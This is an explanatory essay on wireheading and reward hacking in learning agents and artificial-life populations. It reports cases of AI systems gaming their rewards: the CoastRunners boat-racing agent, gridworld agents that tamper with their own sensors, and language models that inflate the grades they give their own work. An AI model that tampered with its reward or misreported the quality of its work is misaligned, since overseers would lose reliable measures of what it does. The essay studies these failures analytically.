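# Wireheading under survival selection: can agents exploit a reward signal when no reward function is given?

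## What are wireheading and survival selection, and why does their combination look impossible?

An agent wireheads when it alters or directly stimulates its own reward signal, at the expense of whatever the signal was supposed to track. The idea comes mostly from research on artificial agents that learn from rewards. Survival selection happens in a population whose members nobody scores. They live, reproduce or die, and whatever leaves descendants becomes common. Evolution in nature works this way. Since the early 1990s, so have simulated worlds built by researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers. Wireheading in these worlds looks impossible because it seems to need a reward, and nobody has supplied one.

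### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to obtain as much reward as it can over the long run. The agent's policy is its current way of choosing an action in each situation. As the agent acts, it receives a stream of numbers, called the reward signal, and the learning process adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high totals become more frequent. The reward function is the rule that turns events and internal states into those numbers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The learning process increases the robot's reward without checking whether the kitchen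 is tidy, and the designer hopes that the reward will increase only if it is.

Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In the best-known case, engineers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and went round in circles knocking them over. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the course, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The reward signal was accurate throughout, because the boat did hit the targets and the game awarded points for them.

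In wireheading the agent interferes with the signal itself, or with the mechanism that produces it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, contains about the plainest case one could build. An agent moves around a grid, and one tile on the grid lets it modify its own sensors so that every later reward reading is the largest number the program can safely handle, roughly 10^16. No honest behaviour on the grid comes anywhere near that. (The tile is a close relative of the "delusion box" of the theoretical literature, a device through which an agent rewrites its own observations.)

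Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term "wireheading" to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively, and they class it as a subset of reward hacking. They also induced it on a small scale by having language models write one-sentence summaries and grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and quality were both about 0.20. When the models graded themselves but the grade did not affect the reward, the grades exceeded true quality by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade set the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added the rest.

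The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. A designer can fix the boat's behavior by rewriting the rule, for instance by rewarding progress along the course. Rewriting the rule won't stop an agent that can overwrite the result, so, as Africa and Ting point out, the designer has to put the signal out of that agent's reach.

### Fitness, with and without a score

Biologists often define fitness as an organism's expected number of offspring, the definition that *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) cites. A slightly wider definition, better suited to comparisons over many generations, is an organism's expected contribution of descendants to later generations, so offspring who die childless count for little. Both definitions use expected values because luck affects how many descendants an organism actually has. For example,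 an organism that is excellent at staying alive may never meet a mate.

In most artificial evolution, the experimenter writes an explicit fitness function, a score that decides which candidates reproduce. Pichler (2009), in *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, describes the usual cycle, in which the program generates random candidates, scores each one, copies the high scorers with mutations, and repeats until a candidate is good enough. The designer must know in advance what to score, and this gets harder as the behaviour gets more complicated. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, recall that other researchers tried and failed to evolve schooling in artificial fish, and concluded that writing a score that captures schooling can be at least as hard as designing the fish's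 controller by hand.

Survival selection removes the score. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes an early example, a flat world of organisms with small neural networks for brains. The organisms can eat, mate, fight and move, and everything they do uses energy, including the activity of their neurons. An organism that runs out of energy dies and becomes food. When two organisms overlap and both activate their mating behaviour, they produce a child with a mixture of their genes. Once a population sustains itself through births, Yaeger writes, "there is no fitness function except survival."

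Most random organisms fare badly, so PolyWorld uses a makeshift score until a self-sustaining population appears. Organisms earn credit for eating, mating, living out a full lifespan, dying with energy in reserve and moving about. Some runs never needed this stage, and others never got out of it. PolyWorld is an example of survival selection only after the score is dropped.

Channon and Damper's own world, Geb, is simpler. It is a grid, usually 20 squares by 20, with room for one organism per square. An organism can turn, move forward, kill whatever is in front of it, or reproduce with it. There is no food or store of energy, and no rule removes old or weak organisms. An organism disappears when another kills it or a newborn takes its square. The purpose of such worlds is usually open-ended evolution, which Pichler describes informally as the continuing production of new forms without convergence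 on a best one. Such a simulation has no task to complete and no natural end point.

The word "survival" can mislead a little, because staying alive counts only as far as it leads to descendants. *Evolving Morphological and Behavioral Diversity Without Predefined Behavior Primitives*, by Pichler and Cañamero, describes a world in which an agent reproduces only if it moves energy from its own life store into a separate reproductive depot. Doing so endangers the agent and, when it succeeds, creates a new competitor nearby. Evolution still cannot drive this investment to zero, because a lineage that invests nothing has no offspring to inherit the habit.

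### The puzzle

Each of the hacks above raises a number without achieving what the number was supposed to stand for. Geb has no such number. Success there is just having descendants, so births are not a proxy for success at some other task that an organism could fake, and there seems to be nothing to exploit.

This argument treats two different scores as one. An explicit fitness function determines which agents reproduce from one generation to the next, while a reward function determines which behaviours learning strengthens within a single life. A designer can leave out both, and the agents may still turn out to have a reward function, as animals apparently do. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts AI research, where an engineer provides the reward function, with biology, where motivation ultimately comes from evolution across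 generations. "No reward function is given" can therefore describe three different kinds of agent.

Some agents have no inner reward at all. The organisms in Geb do not learn during their lives, and neither do Pichler and Cañamero's agents; all their adaptation happens through reproduction. PolyWorld's organisms do learn, but by a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. In Yaeger's version the strength of a connection from neuron j to neuron i changes at each step by

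η × (a_i − 0.5) × (a_j − 0.5)

where a_j is the sending neuron's activity, a_i is the receiving neuron's activity one step later, both between 0 and 1, and η is a learning rate set by the genes. If both activities lie on the same side of one half, the change is positive. If they lie on opposite sides, it is negative. No term for reward appears anywhere. PolyWorld brains do receive a reading of the organism's energy level, which looks rather like a reward signal, but no learning process pushes the organism to raise it. A mutant whose reading stuck at "full" would have a broken gauge, and calling it a wirehead would be a mistake.

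Other agents have an evolved reward, a reward function that offspring inherit with mutations and that selection shapes. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. This link to fitness helps define "reward hacking", a term that refers to a reward's purpose, for evolved rewards, which nobody intended for anything. One can take an evolved reward's purpose to be the contribution to fitness that led selection to keep it. Under this convention, an agent hacks the reward when it gets the reward without making that contribution.

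An agent could also tamper with an evolved reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stresses that an implemented reward function is a real object that converts information into a number, and that an agent seeking reward may have an incentive to alter the object or its output. It gives pleasure-inducing drugs as a human parallel. The same reasoning applies whether an engineer wrote the function or evolution produced it.

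A vestigial reward is an evolved reward that persists after it has stopped serving fitness. This can easily happen because the right reward depends on the environment, which changes. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* adds that when agents evolve together, the behaviour of some affects the fitness of others, so the reward function has no clear point at which to stop evolving.

### One creature in each case

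A hypothetical creature forages in a world of red berries and red pebbles. Only the berries supply energy. The creature constantly burns energy and reproduces when it has stored enough. It might eat berries, chase pebbles, or find a way to set its own reward signal to the maximum.

Suppose first that the agent has no inner reward, only inherited wiring that turns it towards red things. It will eat berries, and it may also waste effort on pebbles if the wiring cannot tell the two apart. Going after pebbles would just be a clumsy reflex, because the agent has no reward signal for the pebbles to trigger or for it to set itself.

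Suppose the creature has evolved to receive one unit of reward whenever something red touches its mouth. While berries are plentiful and red pebbles are rare, it learns to seek berries, and its reward and fitness rise together. An occasional pebble does little harm. But if scratching a certain spot on its head happens to trigger the same reward circuit at full strength, the creature can wirehead by learning to scratch that spot, which gives it the maximum reward with nothing red nearby.

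Finally, suppose the berries die out. The creature's descendants live on green leaves, which they eat by reflex, but they still inherit the old rule about red, and only pebbles satisfy it now. A descendant that spends its days on pebbles is proxy-seeking, because it pursues a real, untampered stimulus that still yields reward but no longer helps fitness. Its senses are correct, and the rule works as it always did. Scratching is still possible and is still wireheading, though it now displaces pebble-chasing and may also take time and energy from eating leaves.

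Taking the stimulus away distinguishes the two, because without the pebbles the proxy-seeker's reward stops while the scratcher's continues. A creature that held a red petal over its eye would be harder to classify if its rule responded to the sight of red. It would count as a wirehead, like the agent on the AIXIjs tile, because the senses that feed the rule are part of the mechanism that produces the signal.

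None of this tampering raises the creature's fitness, which depends on how many descendants come to exist and is not stored anywhere in its head. If the scratcher drives its signal to 10^16 but starves before it breeds, it has no descendants. The same applies to a reward that counts births. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* proposes a reward of +1 for every newborn and −1 for every death, each weighted by genetic similarity to the agent. An agent with access to that tally could add a million newborns to it without any being born. An agent therefore cannot raise its fitness by changing a number in its head, and that part of the puzzle is correct, but a learning process inside the agent responds to the number rather than to how many descendants the agent has.

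Resolving the puzzle requires answering four questions. How could an inner reward arise when nobody writes one? Under what conditions would an agent that has one tamper with it or pursue an empty stimulus? What does survival selection then do to that tendency? Can agents with no inner reward cheat in some other way?

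## Where does a reward signal come from when nobody writes one?

Births and deaths determine which genes spread, but they give an individual almost nothing to learn from during its own life. An inner reward can evolve because a mutant with a more frequent signal, one that roughly tracks its prospects of leaving descendants, can learn useful behaviour early enough to benefit from it.

### Why births and deaths are too little to learn from

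In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt a classic artificial world in which an agent stores at most 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 units per move. If it starts with a full store and never eats, it starves after about 333 moves. Its death is evidence that something went wrong, but doesn't show which moves were mistakes, and the agent can no longer correct them.

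David Ackley, who created the original version of that world with Michael Littman, looked for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" that could still produce learning and settled on death, according to Out of Control's *Artificial Evolution*. Natural selection can work with so little information because it acts on many lives at once.

A reward for eating arrives much sooner and much more often, so the agent can connect a meal to the few moves that led to it and repeat them the same day. But a meal is only a sign of future descendants, and it is sometimes misleading.

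Part of this machinery has to be inborn. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that pleasure and pain are not features of the physical environment, so animals must evolve to feel pleasure in conditions that help them reproduce and pain in conditions that hinder reproduction. They call the mechanism that makes these evaluations a motivation system. An animal could learn some of its evaluations, but another evaluation would have to guide that learning, so at least one must be innate to avoid an infinite regress.

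The signal also has to come from inside the animal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) criticise the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, in which the environment gives the agent its reward. They note that in animals, internal systems such as the dopamine system generate every reward signal.

### The best reward is usually not fitness

One might expect evolution to favour a reward that simply copies fitness, say one unit for each child born. Singh, Lewis and Barto worked out a way to test this, and extended it in 2010 with Jonathan Sorg. Their framework ranks reward functions by the fitness of the agents that learn from them:

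R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

Here R is a candidate reward function, one that the agent's internal architecture can represent. The agent, including its learning algorithm, stays the same for every R. A history, h, is the complete record of what the agent observes and does over one lifetime as it learns from R in some environment. The fitness function, F, turns a history into a number, such as the number of children produced. E[...] is the average over environments drawn from a given distribution and over chance events within each life. "Argmax" picks the R with the highest average, and R* is that reward function.

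There are two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, the agent looks for behaviour that earns a lot of R during its life, and it never sees F. The outer search is for the R that leads agents learning from it to end up with a lot of F. In nature, learning does the inner search and evolution slowly does the outer one.

The candidate rewards include one that copies fitness, so R* can never do worse on average than that reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed how much better R* can do in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They put a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid, with walls dividing it into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. Whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is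 the number of worms it eats.

With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else, the learning bird ate an average of 1.09 worms per lifetime, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The learning bird did worse because its model of the world assumed that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it didn't track which corridors it had already checked. It expected food where it had found food before, and got stuck.

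The best reward that the researchers found had two parts:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is a payment for doing something it has not done lately. An action that the bird last tried ten steps ago earns about 0.89 this way, six times what the meal itself earns. A bird with this reward ate 408.7 worms in an average lifetime, although its beliefs about where to find them were as poor as before. The reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

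So a reward function that mostly ignores food produced the best-fed birds. Singh and colleagues argue that such rewards compensate for an agent's limitations. An agent could learn the best behaviour from fitness alone if it had a long enough life, a stable world and an adequate memory. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly concluded that an agent with a complete understanding of how the world works would do best by wanting only as many descendants as possible, but that agents without that understanding do better if they also value intermediate things like food and sex.

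A second experiment, from the 2009 paper, shows that such an extra reward needs careful balancing. The agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains fitness only by eating, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. All those that beat the best reward function that simply copied fitness penalised thirst. The most successful penalty was small, with the reward only 0.04 lower when the agent was both hungry and thirsty than when it was just hungry. Some other reward functions kept the agent's thirst quenched much more of the time, but those agents drank so eagerly that they did not eat enough.

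In these worlds, the best reward works well because it differs from fitness, so evolution would not remove the difference even with more time. The difference also lets an agent collect reward without producing descendants. If someone moved the bird to a grid with no worms, it could still collect most of its reward by wandering until it starved, which would be proxy-seeking. The novelty term adds another weakness because the bird stores the record of its recent actions internally. If it could scramble that record so that every action looked new, it would receive the full novelty reward for standing still, which would be wireheading.

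A reward can also fail by leaving something out. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) worked with agents that decided when to mate. When the agents were rewarded only for energy, they lost interest in mating as they learned, and learning worked against evolution. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem. The experimenters wrote both rewards, but the result suggests that selection would act against an inherited reward for energy alone, because agents with it would have few children.

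The framework's fitness function F is explicit, and Singh and colleagues found their best rewards by testing large numbers of candidates, without any population of parents and offspring. Their results show which rewards would increase fitness, and so which ones selection should favor, but none of this work yet shows survival selection producing a reward.

### Evolved evaluations can be wrong and still work

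Batali and Grundy evolved reward functions, but they used an explicit fitness function to do it. Each of their three worlds has just sixteen states and four actions. One rule sets which state follows each action, and another sets how much fitness each state adds. Kanagawa and Doya have since evolved rewards in simulations that have births and deaths but no explicit fitness function.

Batali and Grundy made their worlds abstract on purpose. Many earlier simulations had gauges for the agent's health or energy, and Batali and Grundy thought that marking off the agent's body like this would be a strong clue to what matters for fitness. Their agents receive only the number of the current state, written as four binary digits, so any information about which states are good has to come from evolution.

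In count-flip, the easiest of the three worlds, each action flips one of the state's four binary digits. A state with two 1s adds one unit of fitness, a state with three or four subtracts one, and any other state adds nothing. An agent does best by alternating between states with one 1 and states with two. In the second world, mod-inc, each action adds a number from 0 to 3 to the state's number, which wraps around to zero after 15, and fitness depends on the remainder when the state's number is divided by three. This takes binary arithmetic, which Batali and Grundy expected would be hard for neural networks. In the third, small-world, the rules for movement and fitness each repeat in a short cycle, but the two cycles are out of step, so finding the right action is harder than learning either rule.

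In some of these simulations, the populations evolved motivation systems accurate enough that learning made the agents' behaviour fitter. In some worlds, the learners also outperformed populations whose behaviour was entirely innate, and learning helped their inborn behaviour improve over the generations. In other simulations, neither of these things happened. The results depended heavily on the details of the world and of the agents' networks.

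Even the successful motivation systems systematically misrepresented the worlds in which they had evolved. These errors often improved behaviour. According to Batali and Grundy, they did so by exploiting regularities in the world, making its important features easier to learn, and building a good strategy into the evaluation itself. Similarly, the thirst penalty makes water valuable to an agent that gets no fitness from drinking.

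Some errors in an agent's inherited evaluation may not affect its behavior. In count-flip, every action changes the number of 1s by exactly one. From a state with two 1s, the agent can reach a state with one or three, and from a state with one 1, it can reach a state with none or two. It therefore never has to choose between a state with one 1 and a state with two. Suppose the agent picks actions by comparing its ratings of the states they lead to, and it wrongly rates states with one 1 above states with two. It will still choose exactly as an agent with accurate ratings would, as long as it rates one above three, and two above both none and four. Selection acts on what the agent does, so it cannot correct this mistake.

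Selection can correct an evolved reward only where the reward changes what its carriers do in situations they meet. If none of an agent's ancestors could stimulate their own reward signal, selection will not have favored a reward function that copes well once that becomes possible.

### Ackley and Littman's world

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) combined an evolving reward with survival selection, so no score decides who reproduces. In their world, first described in 1991, agents move around a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls to bump into and carnivores that hunt them. An agent dies if it runs out of health or energy. An agent that stores enough energy makes a mutated copy of itself or mates with a nearby agent, according to the lecture notes *GAs in Scientific Models*.

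Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network takes in what the agent senses and chooses a move. The agent inherits this network's starting weights (the strengths of the connections), and learning then changes them. The evaluation network takes in the same information and rates how good the current situation is with a single number. The agent inherits this network's weights too, but they stay fixed for life.

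Learning makes a move more likely if the evaluation rises after it and less likely if the evaluation falls. In the form that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo give for the rule-based agents that they added to the world, the reward signal at step t is

r_t = E_t − E_(t−1)

where E_t is the evaluation at that step and E_(t−1) the evaluation one step earlier. Suppose an agent takes a step towards a plant and its evaluation goes from 0.4 to 0.5. The reward is +0.1, and the agent becomes more likely to approach plants in future. (These agents use only the sign of the reward, so a rise of 0.3 would have had the same effect.) If the agent's parents had passed on an evaluation that falls near plants, the same learning process would have taught it to keep away from them. This is an evolved reward in the full sense, shaped by births and deaths alone.

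An agent rewarded for changes in its evaluation could still learn to wirehead, even though a constant evaluation gives it no reward. If it found a way to hold its evaluation at the maximum, it would get one burst of reward when the evaluation rose and then nothing. That burst would reinforce whatever the agent had done to cause it. Stopping would lower the evaluation and count as a punishment, so the agent could also learn to keep tampering.

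Batali and Grundy questioned how hard evolution's task is in this world. The evaluation network receives the agent's health and energy as inputs, which determine who dies and who reproduces. A useful evaluation therefore needs little more than the right sign for each input. A reward does evolve here without a score, but these inputs make it an easy case.

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with populations that did only one, and with two baselines that did neither. Populations that did both lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Ackley and Littman reported no measures of variation or statistical tests, and they left out many of the settings needed to repeat the work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo supplied their own settings and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping every run after 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing the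 neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. The table gives the average number of steps before the population died out.

| Population | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed networks, no learning or evolution | 905 | not run |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than the neural networks that had only evolution. Such short runs leave little time for selection to work, and harmful mutations may well have built up faster than selection could remove them. The stopping rule also understates the advantage of having both, since 479 of those neural populations were still alive at the end, compared with 92 of the populations that only evolved.

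The first three rows rank the same in both columns, which makes the ranking more believable. But it is better evidence for the value of learning than for the value of an evolved reward. The learning-only neural populations had no evolutionary inheritance, so selection had not shaped their evaluations, yet they lasted 109 steps longer than the fixed networks. Adding evolution gained another 61 steps, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of better inherited evaluations from that of better inherited actions.

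### Shielding

In Ackley and Littman's longest runs, which went on for more than three million steps, agents at first had to learn that plants were worth approaching. Over many generations, approaching plants became inborn. This is an instance of the Baldwin effect, in which selection gradually replaces a learned behaviour with an innate one. Once the inborn behaviour was good enough, it protected bad evaluations from selection, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding.

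In one family of agents, an early ancestor is born with no interest in plants but inherits an evaluation that rises near them, so it learns to approach them after wandering hungry for a while. A descendant has a mutation in its action network that makes it approach plants from birth. It eats sooner and leaves more offspring, and the mutation soon spreads to most of the population. Then a second mutation reverses the evaluation in one of these agents, so that it falls near plants. This would have been disastrous for the early ancestor, but the descendant already approaches plants, so it eats and reproduces much as before and passes the faulty evaluation to its offspring.

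The faulty evaluation still trains the action network, so it could teach the agent to stop approaching plants. Whether it does depends on how firmly the behaviour is fixed. Under the learning rule that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo give for their rule-based agents, the correction to a choice is, in the simplest case, proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the agent makes that choice. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, where each punishment therefore changes the agent's tendency one-fiftieth as much. An agent that is nearly certain to approach plants may well die of something else before its own evaluation trains it to stop eating them.

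The evidence for shielding is weaker than the argument for it. The new simulations stop at 2,000 steps, far too early for the effect to appear, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave longer runs to future research. The original finding lacks statistics on how regularly shielding occurs.

How far shielding can go also depends on how completely inborn behaviour replaces learning. *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct*, an editorial on the Baldwin effect, explains that if learning has no drawbacks, the replacement stops once every individual can reliably learn the best behaviour. If learning has drawbacks, the replacement continues until nothing is left to learn, provided that some set of genes could produce the best behaviour without learning. Learning usually has a drawback under survival selection, because an agent goes hungry while it works out what to eat.

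Whether genes can encode a behavior matters just as much. Approaching plants helps in every generation, so it can become innate. In the world with food and water in separate corners, the corners change from one life to the next, so genes can't encode the route. Each agent has to learn it, and needs a working penalty for thirst to do so. Selection will maintain rewards that agents need for learning, but a reward for something every agent already does from birth can decay.

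A shielded evaluation is one kind of vestigial reward, and the agent still learns from it. This does little harm while inborn behaviour covers everything the agent meets. If the agent meets something new, it has no inborn response and has to learn one, using an evaluation that may not have been under selection for many generations. A reward can also lose its use because the world changes, a case Bailey (2025) studied with coins.

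## When would an agent with an inner reward wirehead?

An agent can start wireheading by accident or on purpose. It may stumble on an action that triggers its reward signal and keep repeating it, because learning strengthens whatever comes just before reward. Or it may work out that it could control the signal, and plan to do so. Reward hacking in general shows a similar split. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems usually found hacks through random exploration, while recent language models often reason about how their evaluation works and take misaligned actions on purpose.

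The best-known argument that agents will wirehead concerns planners. Most creatures in artificial worlds cannot plan, so for them the accidental route matters more.

### Stumbling on the signal

An agent can wirehead by accident if only three conditions are met: an action it might take by chance triggers the reward signal, the reward follows soon enough for learning to connect the two, and the opportunity recurs. The agent does not need to know that it has a reward circuit, as the creature that learned to scratch its head shows.

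Tomasik (2014) describes a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever. The light is real, so this is proxy-seeking, but an agent could get stuck on a tampering action in the same way. Tomasik adds that a reinforcement learner without boredom or diminishing returns may keep exploiting one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration.

That suggests a remedy: a reward with a ceiling, like the relief of hunger, which stops once the animal is full. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a ceiling protects an artificial agent. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it received a reward for finishing. It also received a reward for relieving three needs: seeing new views, picking something up and opening something. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. The drive D is the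 sum of the squared needs, and the reward at each step is the amount by which D falls:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Whenever D rises, the agent loses as much reward as it can earn by bringing D back down, so it can't collect more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. They failed even though reaching the goal would have earned them more reward. On 200 sample layouts of each task, an agent that used the reset once or twice and also reached the goal could always earn at least 1.46 in total, while an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most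 0.75.

Metoyer warns against concluding that the agents became addicted to the reset. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed the reset on about 6 percent of steps, below the 14 percent expected from a purely random agent. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. The presses probably kept the needs so low that opening the door brought little relief, and so little reward to learn from. In one setting, agents without needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while those with needs and a reset solved it in 1 of 20.

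Even without the reset, some agents got stuck repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again when the needs grew quickly. This relieved one need while the other two grew, so the agents lost reward overall. The habit did not last in the second task.

So a learner can fall into a reward trap that its own reward function does not favour. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards, but the result is relevant to evolved creatures because the reward in Ackley and Littman's world has the same form. Its total over a lifetime is the final evaluation minus the first. That limit on total reward would not guarantee safety from such a trap either.

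Penalizing tampering did help. The agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01 per press, and in all 20 when it was 0.1. Metoyer subtracted this penalty directly from the reward. In an artificial world, tampering would instead use up time and energy, which would discourage a learner only if its reward function registered the loss.

### Planning to seize the signal

To wirehead, a planner must have a model of the world that includes its own reward mechanism, and it must choose actions by the reward it predicts. It must also look far enough ahead to see that tampering will gain it more reward than it gives up along the way.

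In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) ran agents in the gridworlds of AIXIjs, where one tile gives access to the reward mechanism. The agents approximated AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, they sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but when they were made to plan far enough ahead, they wireheaded consistently.

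An agent can tamper at several places between the world and the reward signal. Majha and colleagues list six, illustrated here with the foraging creature that likes red berries.

| What the agent alters | Example | When this would pay |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | It sets the signal to the maximum | Whenever the agent seeks reward |
| The reward function | It rewires the rule so that everything counts as red | Whenever the agent seeks reward |
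| Its observations | It holds a red petal over its eye | If reward depends on observations |
| The process that produces observations | It changes its eye so that everything looks red | If reward depends on observations |
| Its beliefs | It implants the belief that it has just eaten | If reward depends on beliefs |
| The process that forms beliefs | It starts treating any evidence as a sign of food | If reward depends on beliefs |

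The agent gains only by altering something that affects its reward, so if the reward depended directly on the true state of the world, faking observations would not increase it. Majha and colleagues simulated the first four kinds of tampering, and the agents wireheaded in each case. They discussed tampering with beliefs but did not simulate it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out when a planner would take such an opportunity. They imagined a delusion box between the world and the agent, which runs a short program on each observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. But the agent writes the program as part of each action, so it can make itself observe anything. The agent has to discover from experience that the box exists.

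Suppose an agent's observations include a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its expected reward over a fixed number of future steps. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it expects without using the box.

If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets a reward of 1 at every step. If there is no box, it gets at least 0. The expected value of trying is therefore at least P(DB).

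If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one. This is worth at most

P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r)

The agent will use the box once the first value exceeds the second, that is, once P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r). Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects no reward without the box will use it once P(DB) passes 0.50. The threshold is 0.67 for an agent that expects a reward of 0.5 without the box, and 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. The threshold rises with expected reward but stays below 1 unless honest behaviour already earns the maximum, so enough evidence will lead any other agent to use the box.

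The agent may well switch sooner, because the calculation favors the honest option as much as possible by assuming that a world without a box would give the full reward of 1. If the agent instead expects a reward of r in either kind of world, leaving the box alone is worth r, and the agent will try the box once P(DB) exceeds r. For r = 0.5 the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.5, and for r = 0 any nonzero probability is enough.

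Ring and Orseau also considered three agents that do not maximise a reward signal. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It uses the box to fake the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability of 1/128 that the box exists is enough to make faking worthwhile. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce perfectly predictable observations.

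The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The box's output is whatever the agent has programmed, so it provides no new information about the world outside, and watching it takes time away from observing that world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently.

Knowledge-seeking would not necessarily protect an evolved creature from wireheading. The delusion box changes what the agent observes but not how it calculates utility. But a creature's satisfaction at learning something would come from a circuit in its head, and it might be able to stimulate that circuit directly, much as the worm-eating bird could scramble its record of recent actions.

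### What happens when the channel is open

Africa and Ting remove the uncertainty about whether tampering is possible. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a wireheading action is available in every state and gives an expected reward of 1, and that no honest action gives more than some r below 1. Wireheading is then always better for an agent that maximises its reward.

The proof is short. Let γ be the discount factor, the present value of a unit of reward that arrives one step later. An agent that always wireheads collects

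1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the most that any agent could collect. An agent that acts honestly once and then behaves as well as possible collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r. An agent that can earn only 0.2 honestly therefore gives up at least 0.8 each time it does the task. This holds for every γ below 1, so even an agent that cares only about the next step should wirehead.

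Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment tested this prediction. The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote summaries, judged whether film reviews were positive, and did single-digit arithmetic. Each model trained for 500 rounds.

When the grade set the reward, it exceeded true quality by about 0.20 on film reviews and 0.92 on summaries. But the models showed little or no overconfidence about film reviews when the grade did not count, so control over the reward explains nearly all of the film review gap. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed high grade more attractive because the model is less likely to earn one honestly. This fits the delusion box, where agents with a low honest reward switch first.

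Wireheading did not always displace the task. Mistral-7B still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can collect reward from both wireheading and the task. Inflating a grade does not prevent a correct answer in the way that scratching its head prevents a creature from foraging.

The experiment shows that trial-and-error learning will exploit an open channel. The procedure required the models to give a grade every time, so they did not have to find the channel, and they could inflate the grade just by writing a higher number. A creature in an artificial world would first have to come across its equivalent of the grade.

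### When the agent can die

Africa and Ting's proof needs the wireheading action to remain available, and death ends its availability. Suppose that honest behaviour is safe and earns r at each step, while each act of wireheading earns 1 but kills the agent with probability d. Constant wireheading is better for the agent if

1/(1 − γ(1 − d)) > r/(1 − γ)

With r = 0.2, wireheading gives an agent more expected reward as long as d is below about 4 percent when γ = 0.99, or about 44 percent when γ = 0.9. A shortsighted agent will thus accept a much higher risk of death to wirehead than a farsighted one will.

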